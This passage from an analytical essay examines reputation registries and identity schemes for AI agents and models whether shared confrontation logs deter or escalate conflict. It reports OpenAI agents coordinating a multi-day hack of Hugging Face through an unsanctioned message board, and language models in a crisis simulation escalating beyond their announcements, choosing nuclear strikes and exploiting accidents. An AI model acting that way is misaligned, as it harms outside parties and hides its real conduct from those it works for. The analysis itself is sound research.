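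An AI agent's developer is in a similar position to a medieval town that was liable for its merchants' debts. The developer can cut off a customer who cheats, so it might police its customers if their conduct damaged its own reputation. But it seldom sees the deals they make, and honest customers would suffer until it caught the cheats.

In this example the operator is the best target, because it chose the model, wrote the prompt and could have checked the data. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call this link between an agent's act and a human "thin" identity. They think it is necessary but not enough, because agents make many decisions that no human reviews. In their view the law must also give agents their own incentives. That requires "thick" identity, a way to pick out a lasting agent with stable goals, because a penalty that falls on a different AI won't deter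 the one that misbehaved.

One proposal is a legal entity called an A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It would act only through a digital certificate. If it had to pay damages, it would lose money and computing power that the AIs running it need for their own goals. This threat works only if those goals last long enough for the loss to matter. An owner might also close an A-corp with a bad record and open another, so partners would need to see the owner's record too.

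### Should the record survive an update?

*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that existing reputation methods assume fairly stable identities and do not directly address agents whose code changes. After an update, the old record is less useful to a buyer who wants to predict next week's data, because that data depends on the new model and prompt. But the company decides when to update, so if updating wiped the record, the company could cheat and then update.

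A registry could keep the entry under the operator's name and note which version was running. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) similarly recommends an identity that binds the operator, the model or software version, control of the wallet, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour.

Even an agent's version can be hard to identify. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a small experiment on an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini. The experimenter replaced the agent's original self-description, which emphasised being careful, with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories, and then restored the original. According to a second model that scored the answers, the agent did not return to its earlier behaviour. A registry that identified agents by their prompts would have treated it as unchanged.

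*Binding Agent ID* (2025) uses an agent's program as its identity, with a cryptographic proof that nobody has swapped the code. The scheme also ties the program to a verified person. Without that tie, an operator could escape a bad record by changing one line of code.

### Proposals and protocols

Chan and colleagues suggest giving each instance of an AI agent an ID that can link to a legal identity and to certificates about the agent's properties. A trusted intermediary could keep the user's name confidential until somebody needed it, for example to sue. An earlier proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), compares this to the web, where an authority checks who owns a site before issuing its certificate.

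They leave open who would verify the claims in an agent's certificate, and give TRUSTe as an example of how verification can fail. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A study they cite found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

*AI Identity* (2026) explains that the communication protocol A2A handles messages between agents, while MCP, combined with the access standard OAuth 2.1, connects agents to tools. Some newer credentials also name an agent's owner. A service can use these to identify a caller and check what it may do, but not to learn how it treated its last partner. Chan and colleagues add that an OAuth token cannot link an agent's activity across different services, which a shared record has to do.

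*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a standard for public blockchain registries designed to record agents' conduct as well as their identity. The first registries went live in January 2026. An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. A reputation registry stores ratings. A validation registry is meant to store the verdicts of independent checkers, who might rerun a job to see whether the agent did it properly.

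An ERC-8004 record is attached to a numbered token, not to any of the four parties in the table. The token's owner can sell it or rewrite the file linked to it at any time. The data company could link its new model to the old token and keep the ratings, buy a token with better ratings, or register a new one for a transaction fee.

Agents often pay each other through x402, a protocol that builds a payment into a request for a web service. It has no ratings, but anyone can see the payments on a blockchain.

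Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, collected the usage figures in this table on 3 August 2026, except the one for validation:

| System | Who can write an entry | Who checks it | Cost of a new identity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs | Users, developers or auditors | Undecided | Undecided | Proposal |
| A2A and MCP credentials | Whoever issues the credential | The service that receives it | Up to the issuer | Hold no record of conduct |
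| ERC-8004 identity | Anyone | Nobody | A transaction fee | 386,665 identities |
| ERC-8004 reputation | Anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operator | Nobody | A transaction fee | 527,270 ratings |
| ERC-8004 validation | A checker chosen by the agent's owner | The checker | A transaction fee | No confirmed deployment by May 2026 |
| x402 payments | Anyone who pays | The blockchain | A small fee at most | 11.64 million payments in 30 days on one blockchain |

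The x402 payments came to $639,049, or about five cents each, and there were five sellers for every buyer.

### What the registries contain

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every ERC-8004 registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
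| Identities with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a deal | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers in suspicious groups | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median fee for posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

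Only about 7 percent of the 173,473 identities advertised a service in the required form. More than half of the identities on Ethereum had no file.

The August total is not a reliable measure of how fast the registries grew after May, because Jin and colleagues took their figures from a public interface rather than from the blockchains' own logs. They report 40,591 identities on Base, fewer than Xiong and colleagues had found three months earlier. In both studies, most registrations and most ratings are on different blockchains. In August, BNB Smart Chain had 62 percent of the identities but 2 percent of the ratings, while Base had 79 percent of the ratings.

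The ratings are also hard to compare. Some reviewers use a scale of 0 to 5, others use 0 to 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars, so a simple average mixes numbers on different scales.

### Forged praise and false accusations

The first draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required an agent that accepted a job to authorise its client to give feedback. A later version kept this rule and required the agent's signature. The rule stops strangers from making accusations, but an agent that plans to cheat can refuse to sign. The contracts that Xiong and colleagues studied no longer have this rule, so anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operator can rate the agent without having dealt with it.

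Neither version stops an owner from praising his own agent through a second wallet, or two owners from praising each other's agents. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many. Such attacks could happen on a large scale. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 humans behind them.

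As with fake reviews, a few false ratings can change an agent's average substantially because most agents have few real ones. If an agent has four ratings of 95, a single zero drops its average to 76. Xiong and colleagues found that, on each blockchain, the median agent needed only one top rating to reach 90. The contracts don't restrict ratings to between 0 and 100, so a single entry can outweigh any number of real ratings. The most-rated agent has 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one entry of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

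Unlike a successful appeal to the law merchant, an ERC-8004 complaint earns no damages. Posting one on Base costs about a quarter of a cent, and the median x402 payment is one cent. A buyer who has lost a cent therefore has little reason to spend more on a complaint, but a competitor may be willing to pay a quarter of a cent to post a false one.

To find Sybil attacks, Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers whose wallets got their first money from the same source. This does not prove they share an owner, because an exchange or a platform might fund many unrelated customers. But the reviewers in the largest groups also gave one agent after another the same scores under the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

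Among agents that also had other ratings, the suspicious ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The drop was not necessarily due to slander, since most ratings on BNB Smart Chain fell between 70 and 80, and many seem to have come from templates. The study did not test whether anyone lost money by believing a false rating.

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a payment or a completed task. A false accuser would then at least have to buy something. The rule would be less effective against false praise, because an owner can pay his own agent and lose only the fee. Amazon sellers do much the same when they reimburse the people who write their fake reviews.

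Agents can also use a shared record to plan an attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used a shared, unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, an outside company.

### Making forgery expensive

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use payments instead of ratings to assess providers. They collected 66.1 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, from March to August 2026. Their method assesses an unfamiliar provider by following payments outward from providers the buyer already uses.

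Suppose a buyer has paid provider A $10, and another customer has paid A $4 and provider B $6. The connection from the buyer to B is worth $4, the smallest of the three amounts. A cheat who runs B could use a fake customer to pay B $1,000 and lose only the fees. But the fake customer connects B to the buyer only if it also pays A, and that connection is worth at most what it pays A. In the strictest version, B's rating also cannot exceed what the buyer has spent with the providers it already uses.

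Ramji and colleagues tested a looser version on 813 buyers. It ranked the buyer's next new provider first for 23.6 percent of them, while ranking providers by number of customers did so for 3.7 percent. A simulated attacker had to spend 20 percent of what the buyers had spent to manipulate it, compared with 0.9 percent for a rule that recommends whatever similar customers bought.

The cost in dollars is still small. The average buyer in the full data spent about $37, and 20 percent of that is about $7.50. The calculation also counts money paid to honest providers as lost, although an attacker who needed their services anyway would lose nothing.

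*AgentValve* (2026) instead limits how much a buyer can lose. An agent that relies on public scores may risk any amount on a stranger with a good score. Under AgentValve, the limit depends on how much trust honest agents have extended to the stranger's part of the network, and creating more fake identities there does not raise the limit.

Anduin has no way to record a complaint, so it excludes true accusations along with false ones. A provider that takes a buyer's money and delivers nothing may lose her future business, but her payment still counts in its favour.

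## Would a shared record of confrontations deter or escalate conflict?

The agent registries of 2026 are meant to show whether an agent delivers what it sells. A registry could also show how an agent behaves in a dispute: whom it threatened, whether it carried out the threat, and when it gave way. Nobody breaks an agreement to improve his record, because everyone would like to be known for keeping agreements. But a party that expects more disputes may want to be known as dangerous, and it may start a fight just to have a record that shows resolve, meaning willingness to suffer the harm of a fight rather than give way.

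AI agents can have this kind of dispute without weapons. If two agents bargaining over a contract both insist on better terms, the deal collapses and both users lose.

### Fighting for a reputation

Biologists study such disputes with the hawk-dove game, John Maynard Smith's model of animal aggression. Two parties want the same prize, worth V, and each chooses to fight or to yield. A fighter takes the prize from a party that yields. If both yield, each has an even chance of getting it. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser bears a cost of C. *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* gives these standard payoffs, which come to the following when V is 2 and C is 10:

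| | Other side fights | Other side yields |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | −4 | 2 |
| Yield | 0 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating is the better choice whatever the partner does. Here the best choice depends on the opponent: it is better to yield if the opponent will fight and to fight if the opponent will yield. Let p be the probability that the other side fights. The average payoff is then −4p + 2(1−p) from fighting and 1−p from yielding. The two are equal when p is 0.2, which is V/C. In equilibrium, each party therefore fights one time in five, and both fight in 4 percent of disputes.

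Now suppose that a shared record shows who chose to fight, and that being seen to fight is worth W in later disputes. This adds W to the value of fighting, so the two choices are equally good when

p = (V + 2W)/C.

| Value of being seen to fight, W | Chance that each party fights | Disputes in which both fight | Average payoff, including W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 4% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 16% | 0.6 |
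| 2 | 0.6 | 36% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

Raising W from 0 to 1 doubles the chance that each party fights and quadruples the number of mutual fights. It also leaves everyone worse off, even counting the reputation they gain, because each party fights to impress later opponents and its opponents do the same.

The effect is smaller if the record includes only actual fights, so that threatening someone who gives way adds nothing to a party's record. The formula then becomes p = V/(C−2W). With W = 1, each party is willing to fight in a quarter of disputes, and fights break out in about 6 percent.

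Both formulas hold W fixed, so they leave out the fights that a reputation for fighting can prevent. The reputation is valuable because other parties leave known fighters alone. Anyone who is sure that an opponent will fight does better to yield and get 0 than to fight and get −4. The known fighter then wins 2 in each later dispute without fighting, compared with an average of 0.8 before. So a record can cause fights while parties are earning their reputations and prevent fights afterwards. Which effect is larger depends on how many parties have such a reputation, since two known fighters may still fight when they meet.

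### Bystanders who watch other fights

*Eavesdropping and animal conflict* (Johnstone, 2001) includes both effects in one model. It adds a third kind of animal to the hawk-dove game, the eavesdropper, which watches contests between others. *Spoiling for a fight* (Copley, 2001) explains that eavesdroppers hold back until they have seen other animals fight, and are then more likely to fight one they have seen lose. Johnstone shows that selection favours some eavesdropping whenever the harm from losing a fight outweighs the value of the prize, and that eavesdropping is most common when that harm is relatively high.

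A simple version with the same numbers as before shows how this works. An eavesdropper looks at its opponent's last contest. It yields if the opponent won, and fights if the opponent lost or gave way. The other animals either always fight or always yield. The three kinds do equally well when 20 percent of animals always fight, 49 percent eavesdrop and 31 percent always yield:

| | No eavesdroppers | With eavesdroppers |
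|---|---|---|
| Choices to fight | 20% | 45% |
| Mutual fights expected if the two sides chose independently | 4% | 20% |
| Actual mutual fights | 4% | 12% |
| Average payoff | 0.8 | 0.4 |

For a given amount of aggression, eavesdropping reduces the share of disputes that become mutual fights from 20 to 12 percent, because eavesdroppers keep away from recent winners. But eavesdropping also greatly increases aggression, because winning makes eavesdroppers yield in the next contest. The second effect is larger, so fights become three times as common and the average payoff halves.

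Johnstone's own model has the same two effects, and Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals* reports his conclusion that eavesdropping can increase violence. Eavesdroppers in these models see only who won. An animal that always yields has usually lost its last contest, so eavesdroppers in the example attack it 80 percent of the time. A visible record of yielding therefore attracts attacks, even on animals that have never threatened others.

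Some real animals use this kind of information. *Eavesdropping in a territorial songbird communication network* describes a preliminary experiment in which researchers played recorded song to imitate an intruder. Territory owners first heard the intruder interact with their neighbours. When it later sang neutrally near them, they kept some distance if it had seemed willing to escalate with the neighbours, but quickly came close to defend their territory if it had seemed unwilling. The experiment supports the assumption that bystanders learn from other animals' disputes, but it does not measure whether this increases fighting overall.

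### Disputes between groups

People often cannot tell the members of another group apart, and then one person's offence damages the whole group's reputation. *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (Fearon and Laitin, 1996) starts from the fact that peaceful relations between ethnic groups are far more common than large-scale violence. It uses a game in which members of two groups deal with each other to show two ways groups can contain disputes between individuals.

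In a "spiral equilibrium", everyone expects a dispute between members of two groups to spread rapidly through both, and fear of this keeps people honest. Under "in-group policing", people ignore an offence by a member of the other group because they expect his own group to punish him.

Suppose 30 percent of everyone's deals are with the other group, g is 1, and δ is 0.9. If an offence ends honest trade between the groups for ten periods, the offender loses 1.8 in today's terms. If his own group shuns him for ten periods instead, he loses 4.1. Both losses exceed his gain of 1, so either arrangement can deter him.

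Spirals and policing differ greatly in how much is lost when someone makes a mistake. With 100 people in each group, a spiral of ten periods destroys 600 times the profit one trader makes from a deal. If one group shuns the supposed offender instead, he loses 7 times that profit, and the partners he would have dealt with lose the same amount between them. Policing also works better for groups that seldom deal with each other, because a ban on trade between them is then a weak threat.

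In-group policing works only if the group can identify the offender and is willing to punish him. The other side must also believe that the group will punish him, or it may retaliate on its own. The medieval arrangement in which a town answered for its merchants' debts combined in-group policing with the threat of retaliation, because fear of reprisals led the town to police its own members.

### When groups misread the past

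A spiral of conflict can start by accident even when everyone fears it. In *Cycles of Conflict*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014) model how misunderstandings between two groups lead to conflict and why the conflict eventually ends.

In their model, the groups take turns. In each period, a new player from one group responds to the other group's last move and then makes a move towards that group's next player. Players do best by answering peace with peace and hostility with hostility. They know what period it is, but they see only the last move, and a peaceful move looks hostile with probability π, while a hostile one never looks peaceful. There is also a small chance, μ₀, that the other group is truly aggressive and always hostile.

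A player who sees a hostile move can explain it in two ways. The other group may be aggressive, or somebody may have misread a peaceful move earlier and set off a chain of retaliation. After t moves, the chance that the other group is truly aggressive is

μ₀ / [μ₀ + (1−μ₀)(1−(1−π)^t)].

Suppose μ₀ is 0.2 and π is 0.1, and that mutual peace is worth 1, mutual conflict 0, and peace towards a hostile group −1. A player will then act peacefully only if the other group has at most a 44 percent chance of being aggressive.

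| Moves since the last fresh start | Chance that a seemingly hostile group is truly aggressive | Player's next move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | Hostile |
| 2 | 57% | Hostile |
| 3 | 48% | Hostile |
| 4 | 42% | Peaceful |

Hostility after one move is strong evidence of an aggressive opponent because there has been only one chance for a mistake. After four moves, there have been enough chances that hostility is weak evidence, so the fourth player tries peace. If the other group is not aggressive and reads the move correctly, the conflict ends, at least until the next misreading.

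Clearer perception alone may not help much. If π falls to 0.05 in this example, misreadings become half as common, but hostility becomes better evidence of aggression, so a player tries peace after seven moves instead of four. When neither group is aggressive, 86 percent of fresh moves are peaceful at either value of π, because conflicts become rarer but last longer.

Knowing how the conflict began would help. Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain that if memory were not limited, a group would realise that the other side had misread its peaceful act and would try to correct the mistake. A shared log showing the order of events might therefore end such a conflict at once.

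But a long memory can make conflict permanent. In a 2013 model by Dominic Rohner, Mathias Thoenig and Fabrizio Zilibotti, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky discuss, information about each group accumulates and eventually leads to either permanent peace or permanent war. A log that recorded hostile acts without their causes could have a similar effect.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky illustrate their theory with Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought repeated civil wars from the early 1850s. After the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán was murdered in 1948, mobs rioted in Bogotá. The Conservatives took the riots as a Liberal move against them, and all-out civil war followed. Some of the most hard-line leaders led the way to a power-sharing agreement that ended the cycle in 1957. The example fits the theory, but the war could also have ended because the two sides were exhausted or had found acceptable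 terms.

They also cite better evidence that fear can spread hostility. Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues found that Croatians who could receive nationalistic Serbian radio were more nationalistic themselves and more supportive of action against Serbs. But the broadcasts were not a record of past fights, so the study does not show how people respond to such a record.

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether rivals judge a state by its conduct in earlier crises. History is a poor test because a state known for resolve may face few challenges, and perhaps only from rivals determined to fight anyway. Researchers can run the same crisis many times with AI models, but the models may not behave as governments would.

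### Simulated crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, both models announced an intended action and then chose their actual one without seeing the other's choice. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

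The models could see how their opponent's announcements had compared with its actions in the last five turns. They also saw a separate list of major betrayals, in which the opponent had gone far beyond its announcement and taken a nuclear step. These stayed visible for longer, with a score that faded over time. (Another part of the paper describes the memory differently and says that both sides saw the complete history.)

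GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint put it at a disadvantage. In games without a deadline, it usually announced moderate actions and took them, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. It lost all four such games against other models. Payne describes a similar result from his earlier study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros: OpenAI's models cooperated readily in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which proved catastrophic against hostile opponents.

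When a scenario had a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games against other models. In one of those games, it mostly acted with restraint for 18 turns, sometimes after threatening much more. On the next turn, it chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack, citing the gaps between GPT-5.2's statements and actions. Gemini had read the record correctly, but past behaviour was a poor guide once GPT-5.2 faced defeat at a deadline.

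Claude's record was misleading in another way:

| Level of escalation | Claude did what it announced | Claude did less | Claude did more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Overall, Claude did roughly what it had announced 72 percent of the time, so a single score would have made it look fairly reliable. A record would reveal the danger only if it separated minor actions from serious ones. Payne notes that Claude's opponents failed to adapt even though the pattern was in their memory. An agent may therefore misuse a confrontation history even if the entries are accurate.

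Threats seldom made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which included strikes as well as threats. No model chose any of the eight concessions available, however badly it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up 6.9 percent of actions.

The models often cited reputation to explain their choices. While playing against itself, Claude wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". It then chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes. This is the reasoning behind W in the hawk-dove game, since Claude expected to gain from outsiders seeing it fight.

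But the prompts had told the models to reason this way. In one scenario, three allied nations had said they would reconsider their security commitments if their ally backed down. In another, the declining power would face challenges around the world if it gave way. The rules also rewarded aggression, because the side that escalated further gained territory, and territory decided who won. A model that conceded would normally lose ground unless its opponent conceded more. The models' refusal to concede may therefore reflect the game's design as much as their own tendencies.

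Payne concludes that credibility can speed up conflict, mainly from the games in which a model played against itself:

| Game | How each side rated the other's credibility | First nuclear step | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against itself | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against itself | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against itself | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

These games don't support a general rule about credibility. Of the two games in which signals had high credibility, one stayed restrained and the other escalated rapidly. The fastest nuclear step came in the game with low credibility. GPT-5.2's game ran to the 40-turn limit, and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. The models also played different scenarios, so the three games don't isolate the effect of credibility.

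The simulation also produced the kind of misreading that causes conflict in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. Each action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming more severe by accident. The side that took the action knew when this had happened, but its opponent saw only the result. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of games. The AI models could have tried to explain their accidents, but some exploited them instead. Gemini thought that an accident had made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and planned to use that impression to secure its territorial gains.

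None of this measures the effect of a shared record. Payne reports no comparison between games with and without memory of past signals, so memory could have increased escalation, reduced it or made no difference. Each history also covered only one game between two opponents. No third party could consult it before a later dispute, and no model started a game with a reputation from earlier opponents.

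Earlier studies leave the same gap. Payne reports that Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate, and that Max Lamparth and colleagues found models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. He notes that such studies typically use single decisions or simple payoffs, which cannot show how a reputation develops.

### What a log should show

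Whether a log for AI agents deterred or escalated conflict would probably depend on which acts it penalized. Suppose agent A holds something worth 2, such as a delivery slot, and agent B can demand it. If A yields, B gains 2 and A gets nothing. If A refuses and they fight, each gets −4, as in the hawk-dove game. In a single dispute, A does better by yielding, so B makes the demand.

| What later opponents can see | Effect | What can go wrong |
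|---|---|---|
| Whether A yielded | A will fight if yielding would cost it more than 4 in later disputes, and B leaves A alone if B knows this | B doubts that A will fight, and makes the demand anyway |
| Whether B withdrew a demand | B's threats become more credible | B will fight too if withdrawing would cost it more than 4 in later disputes |
| Whether B made an unprovoked demand | B leaves A alone if this would cost it more than 2 in later business | A false or mistaken entry punishes an innocent agent |

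A log that shows who yielded can prevent attacks if everyone knows how A will respond. If B is unsure, it may test A, and A then has to fight to protect its reputation. The danger is greatest when the log also shows that B withdrew a demand, because neither agent can then back down without looking weak to others, and they may fight over something worth 2.

Marking an unprovoked demand as the offence avoids this. A can yield without inviting more demands, because B is the one who loses business. The penalty can also be smaller, since it only has to exceed the 2 that B would gain. This makes a confrontation history more like a record of broken agreements, in which everyone prefers a clean entry. Later partners still have to impose the penalty, most simply by refusing to deal with B.

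A shared log of confrontations must distinguish an attack from a response, much as a second-order record distinguishes cheating from justified punishment. Suppose that one agent in ten is aggressive and attacks in every dispute. The others are peaceful, but the log wrongly shows them attacking in 5 percent of disputes. An agent with one attack on its record then has a 69 percent chance of being aggressive. If it has two from unrelated disputes, the chance rises to 98 percent. But if the second attack was a reply to retaliation for the first, and any peaceful agent would have replied the same way, it adds no evidence and the chance stays at 69 percent. A log that lists both attacks without showing how they are connected makes the agent look much more dangerous than the evidence warrants.

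The context also has to be verified. Each side has a reason to describe its own attack as a defence, and an agent could provoke its opponent in private and then report the public response. On the blockchain registries, where a false complaint can cost a fraction of a cent, an aggressor could post the first accusation. A signed record of both agents' messages could show who made the first threat, but not whether it was justified, for example because the other side had already broken a contract. Someone would still have to judge that, as the law merchant did.

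Accidents are the hardest claims to verify. A log could show that an agent exceeded its instructions because of a software fault, but only if someone other than the operator examined the fault. Otherwise aggressors would call their attacks accidents, and later partners would stop believing the claim. In Payne's simulation, only the model responsible was told about an accident, so its opponent could not have checked any explanation.

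The in-group policing that Fearon and Laitin describe could limit the damage while the facts are unclear, because an operator can stop or correct its own agent faster than a stranger can establish blame. Other operators would have less reason to retaliate if the log showed both the offence and the operator's response. This only works if the record is attached to the operator, since an aggressive agent could otherwise return under a new name.

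In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, conflict ends when each side can no longer infer much about the other from past hostility, and letting old entries in a shared record expire could have the same effect. But if the entry for the first attack expired before the entry for the retaliation, the victim would look like the aggressor, so entries from the same dispute should expire together.

These recommendations are inferences from the models, and researchers have not yet tested them on AI agents. Tewolde and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues gave agents records of cooperation and cheating, not of threats and concessions. Payne studied threats but did not vary the record. A test could put the same agents through the same disputes with no log, with a log of who fought and who yielded, and with a log that also showed who started each dispute. The agents would need to meet new opponents who could read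 the log, and the prompts should not tell the agents that backing down looks weak.
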